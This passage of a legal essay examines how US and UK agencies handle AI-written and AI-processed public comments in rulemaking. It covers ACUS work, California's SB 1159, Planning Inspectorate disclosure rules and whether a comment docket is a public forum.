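How an agency uses the tool affects the legal risk. Slides by Erickson (2026) for a Chesapeake Bay science committee list uses such as grouping duplicates, detecting each commenter's stance, summarising comments and suggesting ways to simplify or clarify written responses. One official quoted in the slides uses AI only to find which letters to read. If AI picks the wrong letters, a person may still notice. But if a summary leaves out the double-counted saving and nobody opens the comment, the EPA has failed to answer a significant point, and a court is unlikely to accept the software's mistake as an excuse.

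Corcoran (2023) identifies the four functions of public comment as accuracy, accountability (including judicial review), democratic legitimacy and "the right to be taken seriously". An AI-written comment can serve accuracy and accountability quite well, but it does less for legitimacy. Nobody would feel slighted if an agency skimmed a comment that no person had written, whereas a resident whose own letter was read only by a model would have a stronger complaint.

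Erickson's list also includes detecting AI-generated comments and citations. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a 2024 bill in Congress would have had the White House budget office give agencies guidance on tools for identifying computer-generated comments. It did not become law. Agencies can use this kind of screening most safely to decide which comments to check first. Even good detectors wrongly flag some human writing, so an agency that deleted every flagged comment would discard comments from people the act plainly protects.

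ACUS has returned to the subject, and on 26 October 2026 it published a request for comments in the Federal Register titled "Processing Public Comments in Agency Rulemaking" (document 2026-21742). Comments are due by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026). The project will study how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, and ACUS expects its members to consider it in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). That update, from April, lists AI as a tool for agencies but does not mention AI-written comments. Commenters could ask ACUS to settle what it left open in 2021.

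### Disclosure in Britain

The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to search a planning application for grounds of objection and write the letter using AI. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that some AI-written objections had cited past decisions that did not exist.

A person who buys a letter from Objector and sends it is in much the same position as the resident in case B, so a rule against comments without a person behind them would not affect the service. Under British planning law, the letters also carry less weight than their number suggests. Councils must take objections into account, but they decide on planning grounds such as traffic or loss of light, so a hundred letters about traffic raise only one issue.

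The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, lets people use AI in the material they submit. Its September 2024 guidance asks them to disclose that use, name the tool and its sources, and identify what the tool created or changed. They remain responsible for checking that the material is accurate. This is close to ACUS's approach, except that submitters flag the AI use themselves, so the agency doesn't have to guess. The guidance covers only the Inspectorate's own cases, not the first round of objections, which go to local councils.

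### California's narrower definition

By contrast, SB 1159 excluded AI systems from "person" and similar terms in California's Administrative Procedure Act. California had a stronger reason than the federal government to do this. A federal agency only has to respond to significant comments, but a California agency must summarise and respond to every objection or recommendation directed at its proposed rule, though it may group repetitive ones. An AI agent that filed 5,000 different objections could therefore create far more work for a California agency than for a federal one.

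The change protects an agency that receives comments from software that isn't acting for anyone. It helps less against the association, which is still a "person" and can say that it submitted the comment itself. California courts can also strike down a regulation as arbitrary or lacking evidence, so an agency that ignored a real error in its figures could lose even if it had no duty to answer the comment that pointed it out.

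A federal agency could not copy California by adopting its own definition of "interested persons". Congress put that phrase in the statute, and courts interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

### Whether a docket is a forum

Agencies use a docket to receive comments and usually to publish them for everyone else. The First Amendment barely applies to receiving comments, because officials have no constitutional duty to listen. It is more likely to apply to publishing them, which looks more like opening a noticeboard.

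No court seems to have decided whether a federal rulemaking docket is a forum. The closest decision is *PETA v. Tabak* (2024), which concerned comment threads on the National Institutes of Health's Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency used a filter to hide comments containing words such as "animal", "testing" and "cruel" because it considered them off topic. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the threads were limited public forums and that the filter was unreasonable, since many of the agency's own posts were about research on animals.

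A docket is similar in that anyone may comment, but only on the proposed rule. The government could answer that a docket is its own record of a decision, and that it has never promised to post every letter. If a court found that a docket is a forum, it would very probably be a limited one, and an agency could treat AI-written comments differently for reasonable, viewpoint-neutral reasons. Saving staff time might be such a reason, though saving space would not. Storing AI comments in a separate folder that the public can search, as ACUS suggests, should easily meet that standard. Automatically deleting comments flagged by an unreliable detector would be more like the filter in *Tabak*.

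For most commenters, a First Amendment claim would add little to a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. The constitutional claim could at best get a comment into the docket, whereas the act requires the agency to consider the comment and answer it if it is significant. A constitutional claim would matter if an agency hid AI-written comments on only one side of an issue, because viewpoint discrimination is unlawful even when the comments are too minor to require an answer. It could also matter when an agency invites comments on something the act exempts. Excluded commenters might be able to bring a constitutional claim sooner, because they could sue over the exclusion itself, while a challenge under the act normally has to wait for the final rule and be brought by someone the rule harms.

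It would matter most in a state like California, where the statute no longer helps the agent. There the association would have to persuade a court that a comment was its own speech even though none of its members had read it. Under the federal act, a building firm could challenge the runoff rule over the double-counted saving without showing that anyone had meant to mention the double-counting.
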